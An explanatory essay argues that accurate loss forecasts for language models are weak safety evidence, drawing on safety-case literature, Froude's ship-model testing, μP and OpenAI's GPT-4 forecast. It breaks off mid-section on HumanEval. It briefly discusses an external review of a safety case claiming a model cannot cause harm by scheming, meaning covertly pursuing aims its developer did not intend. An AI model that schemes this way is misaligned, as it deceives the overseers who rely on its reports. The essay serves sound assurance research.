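# Why accurate forecasts of a language model's average loss are weak grounds for claims that it is safe

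## Loss forecasts and what a safety case needs from its evidence

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it, a developer runs it on an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts those tokens. Since about 2020, developers have been able to use small, cheap training runs to forecast roughly what loss a much larger model will reach, and some of these loss forecasts have been very accurate.

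The same developers have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to build and release. An accurate loss forecast is weak evidence of safety, though it can look like a sign that they understand what they are building. This weakness has more to do with what the loss measures and what evidence a safety claim needs than with the quality of the forecasts.

### The loss and how to forecast it

The loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) of a model on a text of N tokens is

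L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability that it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on to the end. Take a sentence of four tokens, "Salt dissolves in water", and suppose that a model gave them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Minus its natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0.01 | 4.61 |
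| dissolves | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| in | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The last column adds up to 7.93, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.98 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Most of the loss comes from the first word, since almost any word can open a sentence. A second model that gave "Salt" 0.02 and "dissolves" 0.025 would have the same loss, although it gave the right verb half as much probability.

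Developers measure the loss on a held-out set, text they keep out of training, because a model can do well on its training text by memorising it.

If a developer trains a series of models by one recipe, each with more computation than the last, the losses fall close to a smooth curve. The curve is a scaling law, and one common form is

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above c is the reducible loss.

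In an example with invented round figures, a developer trains small models on 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.20, 2.89 and 2.65. The curve with a = 1.5, b = −0.1 and c = 1.7 passes through all three points, and each tenfold increase in compute along it removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. (Developers use more than three runs in practice, because three runs are only enough to set the three constants, with none left to test the fit.) The curve predicts a loss of 2.30 at 10,000 units. The developer then trains the large model by the same recipe and compares its loss with that prediction.

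The fits can be very good. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, reports only tiny deviations from a simple curve across dozens of runs and several orders of magnitude. It compares model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The loss falls predictably if all three grow together, but a shortage of one limits the gain. The paper also notes that the curve's floor, which is the entropy (inherent unpredictability) of the text, is hard to estimate beforehand.

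### Safety cases and the inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the method formally, in 1965, and aerospace, carmaking and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for the most capable AI models might contain. It needs an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million, and a scope, which fixes the system and the conditions of use. The argument connects the evidence to the objective. The burden of proof is on the developer, so reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

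One common notation divides the argument into claims, evidence, and the steps that join the two. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use it in *Safety case template for frontier AI* to draft a case about cyberattacks. One kind of step in their draft, substitution, matters a good deal for loss forecasts. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to establish. For example, to show that a model is poor at finding flaws in software, a developer might show that it fails a set of test exercises. The step is sound only if the exercises represent the real work, so the developer also has to claim that they do and support that claim. Goemans and colleagues call anything that would break the argument a defeater and want defeaters written into the case.

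Their draft is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system lacks the ability to cause a given harm, even with every safeguard removed. The main alternatives are control arguments, in which the system has the ability but safeguards will contain it, and trustworthiness arguments, in which the system has the ability but will reliably refrain from using it. Inability is the simplest of these to argue, and Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases for AI to depend on it. They did not expect this to last, because models keep gaining abilities.

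Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a poor safety case can give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, object that AI safety cases tend to rely on tests at the end of development. They say aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is only one part of the argument.

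### When evidence earns confidence

It is easy to find evidence that agrees with a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for making safety cases more rigorous, ask for more: the evidence has to discriminate between the claim and its negation. One measure that they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is near 1 for evidence that one would hardly ever see unless the claim were true. It is zero for evidence that is equally likely either way, however impressive that evidence looks. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally want engineers to put numbers into it. They think that asking the question informally does most of the good.

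Bloomfield and Rushby's worked example concerns a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether a program has passed a test. The engineers have checked the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the program, but the requirements have changed a little since then. The old checks don't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so without more information Bloomfield and Rushby give the evidence zero value.

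In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) later applied the same test to a real inability case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend), citing the model's poor results on tests of stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances). The review found that these results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model lacked these abilities on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that mattered, that it lacked them in actual use. A loss forecast is much less direct evidence for such a claim, because DeepMind's tests measured the abilities themselves on a finished model.

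### The example: a forecast offered as evidence of a missing ability

Suppose a developer claims that its next model will lack a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The developer's evidence is a forecast of the model's loss, made with a method that accurately predicted the loss of earlier models.

A loss forecast supports a claim that a model is safe only if four conditions all hold. The forecast must be accurate. The loss must determine which abilities the base model has, where the base model is the model after it has learned to predict text and before any further training. Those abilities must determine what the released system can and will do. Finally, someone other than the developer must be able to check the first three conditions. Establishing one of the four does not help establish the others.

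The developer's position is strongest on the accuracy of its loss forecasts, but a record of accurate forecasts does not guarantee that the next one will be accurate. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes scaling laws as derived from observation, not from "inviolable principles". Researchers have proposed theories to explain them. A curve fitted to models trained with one recipe is also weak evidence about a model trained with another.

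Inferring a model's abilities from its loss is a substitution of the kind that Goemans and colleagues describe, and it needs its own support. An accurate forecasting method only gives the developer reason to believe the predicted loss. Only the loss itself could help distinguish a model with the dangerous ability from one without it. Suppose that a loss of 2.30 is 90 per cent likely for a model that lacks the ability and 85 per cent likely for a model that has it. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure of how strongly this loss supports the claim that the model lacks the ability is then 0.05/1.75, or about 0.03. A close and well-tested link between loss and that ability would make the figure much larger, so much of the dispute is about whether such links exist.

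After pretraining, which produces the base model, developers shape the model's behaviour in post-training, using examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward). They may also connect it to tools, memory and other software. An inability claim has to hold for everything that people can later make out of the model, so the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a safety margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for further training with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. A forecast of the base model's loss includes no such margin. It also does not show what a system will do, as opposed to what it can do, which becomes the main question once the inability claim fails. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had a similar difficulty, because they could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory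 and guardrails.

Outside review matters because developers, like everyone else, tend to find what confirms their beliefs. Buhl and colleagues say a core lesson from other industries is that safety cases fail without a capable reviewer. Such review is feasible, within limits. The DeepMind review took six people about four person-months, with little help from the company. To check a loss forecast, a reviewer would want the small runs, the fitted curve, the held-out set and proof that the forecast came before the result. Developers do not always provide these. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) notes that OpenAI reported predicting some of GPT-4's task performance from far smaller runs but did not disclose how.

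High confidence in one part of a safety case does not make up for doubt about the others. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated that to be 95 per cent confident in a seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case, one must be 99.3 per cent confident in each component. Their calculation treats the components as independent and all necessary, and they warn that other structures could give higher overall confidence. On the same assumptions, the four requirements of the example would each need almost 99 per cent. If a reviewer were 90 per cent confident in the forecast and 70 per cent confident in each of the other three requirements, confidence in the whole argument would be 31 per cent. Perfect confidence in the forecast would raise that to only 34 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, and a low result means that the argument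 gives little support to the claim, which might still be true for other reasons.

### Where the argument comes from

A developer can predict its next model's loss almost exactly and still not know whether the model will have a particular dangerous ability. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and only a tiny fraction of them may bear on that ability. Further training and new tools then change the system whose loss the developer forecast. Outsiders often have to take the forecast on trust. A more precise forecast would not fix any of these problems, because they concern whether the forecast supports the claim that the model is safe.

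The central argument comes from a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, who included Jared Kaplan, a leading figure in the early work on scaling laws. They accepted that the loss was predictable but argued that specific abilities were not. Their clearest example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model family. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time, but accuracy rose to 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion. Versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25 per cent, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 per cent. They wrote that such jumps present "significant challenges for safety assurance", since a harmful ability might arrive in the same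 way.

Ganguli and colleagues explain that a model's average loss can change smoothly while its ability at a particular task jumps, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. They compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day. If one token in a million of the held-out set requires some skill, and a new model makes the right token twenty times as likely in each of those places, its loss there falls by about 3 nats. The overall loss falls by only about 0.000003 nats, which is far too small a change to show up in any practical forecast.

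Even after training, a language model's ability may also stay unknown until someone asks for it, because people can give the model any input. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players soon found that with the right inputs it would discuss any subject.

Other writers have since repeated the point about loss many times. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls loss an unreliable predictor of performance on individual tasks, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites Ganguli and colleagues for the same point. These restatements show how widely people hold the view but add little evidence for it. The full argument combines this work on loss and abilities with the safety-case literature on evidence and review and with research on how later training changes a model. One of the closest things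 to a single statement of it is a short passage in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning. The passage observes that scaling laws describe average behaviour within a controlled family of experiments, and that a model whose average improves smoothly may still fail catastrophically in rare safety-critical cases. It recommends combining scaling predictions with stress tests and evaluations of particular tasks.

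Later studies offer a serious reply to the claim about sudden jumps. According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), they traced the apparent unpredictability to the choice of metric and showed that the abilities of large models can be predicted from small ones. The addition results show how a metric could make progress look sudden. If a model scores only when it gets all three digits right, and its chance of getting each one right independently rises fairly steadily from 20 to 43 to 93 per cent, its score will jump from about 1 to 8 to 80 per cent.

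If the reply is correct in general, developers can forecast abilities, and a forecast of the dangerous ability itself would be much better evidence than a forecast of the loss. It is not yet clear how generally developers can do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will have emerged in models with up to four times their compute. It also judges that forecasting the ability changes that matter most for safety remains underdeveloped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that even developers often struggle to predict how models acquire new abilities.

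The best reason not to dismiss loss forecasts is that loss is among the few properties of a frontier model that anyone can predict in numbers before training starts. Ganguli and colleagues found that lower loss goes along, on average, with better performance on many tasks. They thought this predictability had turned model development from trial and error into something closer to engineering, with costs that a company can weigh in advance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) has a useful standard for simplifications, that they be "true enough" for the decision in hand. A scaling law may well be true enough for deciding whether to pay for a training run, but not for deciding whether to release the resulting model.

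Loss forecasts can still be of some use in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues include mathematical predictions among possible kinds of evidence, citing Ganguli and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues want assurance to begin well before the final tests, when there is little else to measure. At that stage, a loss forecast can serve as a check on the training run. If the large model's loss is far from the forecast, the model differs in some way from the small ones, and the developer has reason to distrust whatever else it inferred from them.

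## Froude's ship models: when a small test is evidence about a full-size machine

Naval architects had to predict the behaviour of large machines from small ones long before anyone trained a neural network. According to Molland and Wilson's *The Development of Hydrodynamics*, naval architects in the early 1860s understood little about how water resists a moving ship, and they often installed engines with the wrong power for the speed they wanted. William Froude (1810–1879), an English engineer who had worked on railways, solved much of this problem by towing model ships. Shipbuilders still use a version of his method. Froude's work is a fair standard for judging loss forecasts, because few people dispute that his small experiments were good evidence about full-size ships.

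### Towing the models and the ship

In 1867 Froude built hulls of two experimental shapes, Swan and Raven, in lengths of 3, 6 and 12 feet. He towed them along the River Dart behind a steam launch and recorded the speed and the pull on the cable. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *One of four original Swan and Raven models*, his main aim was to learn how to scale model results up to a ship. With each shape in several sizes, he could look for a rule for converting results from one size to another.

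Wind and waves on the river spoiled some of the measurements, so Froude obtained £2,000 from the Admiralty for an enclosed tank and agreed to pay for any overrun. Barton's *William Froude the father of hydrodynamics* says that Froude built the 85-metre tank at his home in Torquay in 1872. A carriage drew each model along at a steady speed while Froude measured its drag. The first model he tested there was of HMS Greyhound, a wooden warship about 172 feet long.

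Froude had noticed that hulls of the same shape but different sizes make the same pattern of waves when their speeds are in proportion to the square roots of their lengths. He called these corresponding speeds. He also divided a hull's resistance into two parts, the friction of water along the hull and a remainder that comes mainly from making waves. He proposed that hulls of the same shape, moving at corresponding speeds, have the same remainder per ton of water displaced.

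Other naval architects at first had a low opinion of the proposal. They changed their minds after a larger vessel towed the real Greyhound and Froude compared the pull with his prediction from the model. Towing was a better test than a run under steam, because some of the power of a ship's engine is lost in the machinery and the propeller. Molland and Wilson describe the agreement between prediction and measurement as substantial, and Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* calls it very close.

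### Matching the waves

The rule about corresponding speeds follows from how waves travel. In deep water, a wave of length λ moves at a speed of √(gλ/2π), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The waves that keep pace with a ship move at the ship's own speed v, so their length must be

λ = 2πv²/g

Dividing by the length L of the ship gives the length of the waves as a fraction of the hull, λ/L = 2πv²/(gL). Two hulls of the same shape therefore have the same wave pattern when v²/(gL) is the same for both. Engineers usually take the square root and call it the Froude number:

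Fr = v/√(gL)

The Froude number has no units. Multiplying an acceleration (metres per second squared) by a length (metres) gives a speed squared, so the formula divides one speed by another and gives the same answer in feet or metres.

Suppose the ship is 172 feet long and the model is one-sixteenth of that, a little under 11 feet. To match the ship at 10 knots, the model must move at 10/√16, or 2.5 knots. Both then have a Froude number of about 0.23 and make waves about a third as long as the hull. Wave resistance at corresponding speeds is proportional to the weight of water displaced, and so to the cube of length. Each pound of wave resistance on the model therefore corresponds to 16³, or 4,096, pounds on the ship (slightly more if the tank holds fresh water, which is less dense than seawater).

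### Friction and the planks

Friction depends on a different ratio, the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of the moving water with its viscosity, or stickiness:

Re = vL/ν

Here ν is the viscosity of the water divided by its density. A model at one-sixteenth scale and a quarter of the ship's speed has a Reynolds number only 1/64 of the ship's. The model can't match both the ship's waves and its Reynolds number in the same water, because matching the waves requires a quarter of the ship's speed, while matching the Reynolds number requires sixteen times the ship's speed, or 160 knots.

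Froude's solution was to match the waves and calculate the friction separately. He towed planks about 19 inches wide edgeways through the water, with various coatings and in lengths of up to 50 feet. In Froude's *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty on Experiments*, which he dated December 1872, a table gives the mean friction in pounds per square foot at 600 feet per minute, or about 6 knots. Some of the values were:

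| Surface | 2 ft plank | 8 ft plank | 20 ft plank | 50 ft plank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varnish | 0.41 | 0.325 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| Calico | 0.87 | 0.626 | 0.531 | 0.474 |
| Medium sand | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.534 | 0.488 |

Longer planks had less friction per square foot. Froude reasoned that the front of a plank sets the water moving, so the parts behind it pass through water already moving in the same direction. He calculated from the momentum the plank must give the water that the moving layer beside a 50-foot varnished plank should be about four and a half inches thick, which was close to what he saw. But he could not explain why tinfoil, which was smoother than varnish and had much less friction on a short plank, had almost the same friction as varnish on a 50-foot plank. He admitted that the law behind the decline with length "has yet to be discovered".

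Ships were much longer than Froude's planks, so he had to extrapolate. He argued that by 50 feet the friction was falling so slowly that, for a 300-foot ship, it made little difference whether one assumed the fall continued or stopped, and that the truth had to lie between the two. A rough calculation from his table puts the difference at about 6 per cent. On varnish, the friction at a point 50 feet from the front was 0.226 pounds per square foot. If it stayed at that level for the rest of a 300-foot hull, the mean over the whole hull would be 0.230. If it kept falling by about 6 per cent with each 2.5-fold increase in length, as it had between 20 and 50 feet, the mean would be 0.216.

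Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's total resistance at 2.5 knots is 2.5 pounds. We estimate its friction from the plank results as 1.9 pounds, which leaves 0.6 pounds for the waves. Multiplying that by 4,096 gives about 2,460 pounds of wave resistance on the ship. We then use the plank results for a longer and faster hull to estimate the ship's friction as 4,700 pounds, so the predicted total is 7,160 pounds. Scaling friction in the same way as wave resistance, by multiplying the whole 2.5 pounds by 4,096, would give 10,240 pounds, more than 40 per cent too much.

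### The Buckingham pi theorem

Froude worked out his rule for one problem. In 1914 the physicist Edgar Buckingham published a general theorem. Sterrett's *Physically Similar Systems* traces the idea behind it from Newton through nineteenth-century engineers such as Froude. Under the Buckingham pi theorem, any complete relation among physical quantities can be rewritten as a relation among a smaller number of unitless ratios. The number of ratios is normally the number of quantities minus the number of basic units involved.

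For a hull of fixed shape, the quantities are resistance R, speed, length, gravity, and the density ρ and viscosity of the water. That makes six, in three basic units (mass, length and time), so three ratios are enough:

R/(ρv²L²) depends only on Fr and Re

If a model and a ship have the same Froude and Reynolds numbers, the ratio on the left must also be the same for both. This is called similitude, and it holds even if nobody knows the formula that connects the three quantities. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) describes two laboratories that measured friction, one in a pipe apparatus weighing about 25 tons and the other in a tube weighing about an ounce. Their results agreed to within about 2 per cent where the Reynolds numbers overlapped.

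The theorem does not help engineers decide which quantities to list. If they leave out one that matters, the ratios will be wrong or too few, and the mistake will not show up in the algebra. Bolster and colleagues add that complete similarity is impossible unless the two systems are identical, so in practice engineers match the ratios they think are important and judge that the others can be neglected or corrected for.

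### What made the ship test good evidence

Froude measured the resistance of the model and then of the ship, which was what the ship's owner wanted to know, so Froude did not have to argue that one quantity was a good substitute for another. He also had a physical reason to expect one particular ratio to matter, based on how waves behave. The factor of 4,096 therefore came from geometry, and he could not adjust it to improve the fit. He knew that friction would not follow the same rule and measured it separately.

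A wrong theory of waves or a bad estimate of friction would probably have made the Greyhound's results disagree with the model's, so their agreement is the discriminating kind of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for. According to an account from the U.S. Naval Institute (1907), Froude deduced his law from the Greyhound results and the tank models together, which would make the ship a weaker test of the law. However, the Swan and Raven trials came several years earlier, and Molland and Wilson say Froude proposed the law before the ship trial, so the Greyhound was probably a real test.

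A ship's resistance is the sum of many small forces over the surface of its hull. Nobody needed to know the force on a particular plank, because the engine has to overcome the total. Likewise, the fact that a language model's loss is an average is not a problem unless someone uses that average to support a claim about a small part of what went into it.

No one took low resistance as a sign that a ship was safe. In September 1870 HMS Captain, a new British warship, capsized in a gale with the loss of nearly 500 lives because it had too little stability to recover from a heavy roll. Even a perfect forecast of its resistance would not have helped the crew. When the Admiralty paid for the Torquay tank, it also asked Froude to test the rolling of ships there, which required separate experiments.

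Froude's treatment of waves, which relied on matched ratios, lasted better than his friction values, which relied on extending a curve. Molland and Wilson report that as ships grew larger and faster, predictions based on those friction values led to significant errors in power. In 1937 Lackenby plotted Froude's data against the Reynolds number and found that the flow had been partly smooth and partly in transition to turbulence, whereas the flow along a ship is turbulent over nearly all of its length. Towing tanks now make the flow around their models turbulent. In 1957 their international conference adopted a new friction formula, and testers add correction factors that come from comparing models with finished ships.

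### An unmatched ratio and a missing mechanism

Aircraft designers have the same difficulty as Froude, with different ratios. At the cruising speed of the Lockheed C-141, an American military transport jet of the 1960s, the air passing over the wing briefly went faster than sound and then slowed abruptly at a shock wave. To reproduce this in a wind tunnel, engineers match the Mach number, the speed divided by the speed of sound. But a small model in an ordinary tunnel cannot reach the Reynolds number of a large aircraft in flight.

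In flight, the shock on the C-141's wing was in some cases 20 per cent of the chord (the distance from the wing's front edge to its back edge) farther back than the wind tunnel had indicated. This moved the lift backwards and changed the twisting load on the wing. Investigators found that the bending of the real wing accounted for little of the difference, and then turned to the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface, whose behaviour depends on the Reynolds number. Such errors are most likely at high speed and high lift, which also determine how strong the wing has to be.

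Lecture slides from Virginia Tech use the C-141 to illustrate the problem and list remedies, including bigger tunnels, compressed air, cold air, and strips on the model that make the flow turbulent. Cold air raises the Reynolds number because it is denser and less viscous. Bolster and colleagues say that NASA's cryogenic tunnel in Virginia has reached Reynolds numbers of about a billion, close to those of a full-size submarine.

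The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State failed for another reason. It collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for the way a light, flexible deck can begin to twist and then take more energy from the wind with every cycle. A more accurate estimate of the steady push would have made no difference. When engineers test model bridges for this twisting today, they also match the ratio of the wind speed to the product of the deck's width and its natural twisting frequency.

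### How scaling laws differ from similitude

When Froude towed a model at the corresponding speed, its wave resistance per ton was the same as the ship's. Developers of language models have no equivalent of that speed, since there is no known way to run a small model so that its loss matches a large one's. The large model's loss will be lower, and the developer has to predict by how much. Developers use a scaling law with a fitted exponent to do this, because researchers have no agreed list of quantities and ratios from which to derive the exponent for a new recipe.

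So a loss forecast is more like Froude's work with planks, where he measured a trend and extended it. He extended it from 50 feet to about 300, a factor of six, and could argue that the answer lay between two close limits. The developer in the previous section's invented example extends the curve by a factor of 100 in compute.

In 1927 Telfer proposed a purely empirical method of ship testing. He would tow models of the same shape in different sizes, find the slope of the trend by experiment, and extend it to the full-size ship without separating friction from waves. A scaling law extrapolates loss in much the same way. Molland and Wilson consider Telfer's method scientifically sound and useful for research, though too expensive for routine commercial work, which suggests that fitting a trend across sizes is a respectable method.

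But fitted exponents can mislead even where physicists know the right ratios. Bolster and colleagues describe experiments on how fast heat moves through a layer of fluid that is warm below and cool above. A group in Oregon varied the driving ratio, the Rayleigh number, over eleven orders of magnitude, and a single power law with an exponent of 0.31 fitted all the results. A group in Grenoble with a nearly identical apparatus found that the exponent changed to 0.39 at a Rayleigh number of about 2 × 10¹¹. A third set of measurements supported the Oregon result, but the question was still open in 2011. The two exponents give similar results within the range of the experiments, but at a Rayleigh number of 10²⁵, which is typical of estimates for planets and stars, their predictions differ about twelvefold. Even a close fit over many orders of magnitude did not settle whether the exponent would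 change at higher Rayleigh numbers.

If a developer claims only that a model's final loss will be 2.30, the forecast can share two strengths of Froude's test. The developer measures the same quantity at both sizes and can compare the forecast with the finished model. A claim about a dangerous ability lacks the first strength, because the developer has measured loss rather than that ability.

### Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

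The nearest thing to similitude in neural network training is maximal update parametrization, or μP. It applies to the settings a developer chooses before training, above all the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model's weights. If the learning rate is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, training can become unstable. To find the best value, a developer has to try several, which is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a large one.

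Under the usual conventions, the best learning rate changes as the model gets wider, with more units in each layer. This is because each unit adds up signals from all n units in the layer before, multiplying each by a weight. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the typical size of the sum grows only as √n. Making the starting weights smaller, in proportion to 1/√n, removes this growth. During training, the changes to the weights line up with the signals, so the terms no longer cancel and the effect of a step grows as n. With the common training methods, in which the size of a step hardly depends on the size of the error signal, the learning rate for these layers has to shrink as 1/n. A developer who increases the width sixteenfold, from 256 to 4,096, would make the starting weights a quarter as large and divide the learning rate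 by sixteen.

*Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) gives the exact condition. As width grows, three things must keep the same typical size: the outputs of each layer, the error signals that pass back through it, and the change in its outputs after a training step. A developer who meets this condition can tune a small model thoroughly and use the same settings, rescaled, on a large one. As with Froude's models, what has to stay constant and the power of n that keeps it so are worked out in advance from theory, not fitted to data.

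A good choice of settings carries over from the small model to the large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced the transfer method and tried it on models including a version of GPT-3, treats the method's usefulness as a theoretical puzzle. The small model has to be wide enough that its best settings have almost stopped changing with width, but if its loss had also stopped changing, there would be no reason to train the large model. The method works because the best settings level off at a much smaller width than the loss does, so μP alone does not forecast the loss. It does help make forecasts possible, since a badly tuned large model would probably have a higher loss than a curve fitted to well-tuned small models predicts.

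The evidence for the transfer is also limited. According to *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), the first report demonstrated it mostly on small models, and settling whether it holds for very large ones would take extensive trials of different settings at full size, which the method is meant to avoid. The study tested models of up to 10 billion parameters. *u-μP* (2024) notes that nobody had shown good transfer for every setting in use. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that the benefit appears mainly early in training, and that extending it requires changes to weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights. The theory concerns width, and long training runs evidently introduce effects that the original rules do not cover.

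### Loss curves that collapse onto one

Another resemblance to physics comes from *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). It concerns the whole course of the loss during training. The researchers trained models of several sizes, giving each the amount of training that makes the best use of compute at that size, and then rescaled the curves:

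ℓ(x) = [L(x) − c]/[L(1) − c]

Here x is the fraction of its training that a model has completed, L(x) its loss at that point, L(1) its final loss, and c the estimated irreducible loss. Suppose c is 1.7, and a small model has a loss of 3.3 halfway through training and 2.9 at the end. Its rescaled loss at halfway is 1.6/1.2, or 1.33. A much larger model with a loss of 2.5 at halfway and 2.3 at the end has the same rescaled loss at halfway, since 0.8/0.6 is also 1.33. In the actual experiments, the rescaled curves were nearly identical at every size. Physicists call it a scaling collapse when measurements from systems of different sizes fall on one curve after suitable rescaling.

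The collapse suggests that large and small models trained this way make the same relative progress at the same stage, which is better evidence of a common process than a smooth line through their final losses would be. It is weaker evidence than a match between Froude numbers, though, because an engineer can calculate a Froude number from a speed and a length before the test begins, while c is an estimate. In experiments on images, the curves stopped overlapping when the researchers used a value of c far from that estimate. The rescaling also divides by the final loss, so every curve ends at exactly 1 whatever that loss was. A developer who knows the common curve still needs a scaling law, or a good part of the large run itself, to predict that run's final loss.

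## OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

The best-known loss forecast is the one OpenAI made for GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. Although GPT-4 is now an old model, the forecast is still worth studying because OpenAI described its method, made a second forecast about a specific ability, and separately tested the model for dangerous behaviour.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a training run as large as GPT-4's was too expensive to repeat with different settings. OpenAI therefore built training software and methods meant to behave predictably at every size, and it forecast GPT-4's loss to test whether they did.

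### How OpenAI made the forecast

OpenAI used the same methods to train a series of smaller models, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses and extended the curve to predict GPT-4's loss. OpenAI says it made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began and used no partial results from that run.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training set, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised the text from the internet. But the forecast covered only how well GPT-4 would predict that code, and not how well it would predict other text, such as virology papers.

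Extending a curve by a factor of 10,000 can easily go wrong, for example if the curve leaves out the constant c, the irreducible loss. In the first section's invented example, a curve without the constant comes within 0.02 of all three small models' losses, so the error is hard to detect from the small runs. But at 10,000 units of compute, that curve predicts a loss of 2.19, while the curve with the constant predicts 2.30. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a larger error of the same kind for a real 12-billion-parameter model, where leaving out the constant made the forecast 0.50 nats too low.

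The fitted exponent b can also be wrong, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that this error matters more the further one extrapolates. An error of 0.01 puts the forecast of the reducible loss off by about 5 per cent at 100 times the compute of the largest small run, and by about 10 per cent at 10,000 times. A change in the data or the training method can alter the curve itself. Because OpenAI's forecast could have failed in several ways, its success is more informative.

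### How close it came

OpenAI says the curve predicted GPT-4's loss "with high accuracy". It gives no numerical error, only a plot in which GPT-4's loss falls on or very near the predicted line.

The plot's vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word. (A bit is the unit of loss when the logarithms are to base 2, and equals about 0.69 nats.) An error of 0.05 bits would be hard to see because it would cover only one-hundredth of the axis. Yet on the curve from the invented example, lowering the loss by that much at 10,000 units would take about 1.8 times as much compute. GPT-4's true curve may be steeper or flatter, but the plot alone can't rule out an error large enough to matter to the people paying for the run.

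Researchers can report a forecast's error in a few lines. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, fitted a scaling law to small runs and then trained five more models to test it. It lists the predicted and measured loss of each. The largest error was 0.66 per cent and the average was 0.26 per cent.

OpenAI also published its forecast and the result together, about seven months after training ended, so the forecast was not publicly preregistered. I see no reason to doubt OpenAI's account of the timing, but outsiders have to rely on its word for when it made the forecast, and they have no way to learn whether it made others that turned out worse.

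### The forecast of programming ability

OpenAI's second forecast was closer to what a safety case needs, because it concerned a particular ability, writing code. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. For each one, the model writes a Python function, and automatic tests check whether it works. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass.

OpenAI found that the pass rates of its models roughly followed

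−E[ln(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E means the average over a group of problems, C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose, with invented figures, that the left-hand side is 3.6 for a model with 1/100,000 of the large model's compute, 2.4 for one with 1/10,000 and 1.6 for one with 1/1,000. It falls by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast for the large model is 1.6 × (2/3)³, or 0.47. In terms of a typical pass rate, the small models score about 3, 9 and 20 per cent and the large one should score about 62 per cent.

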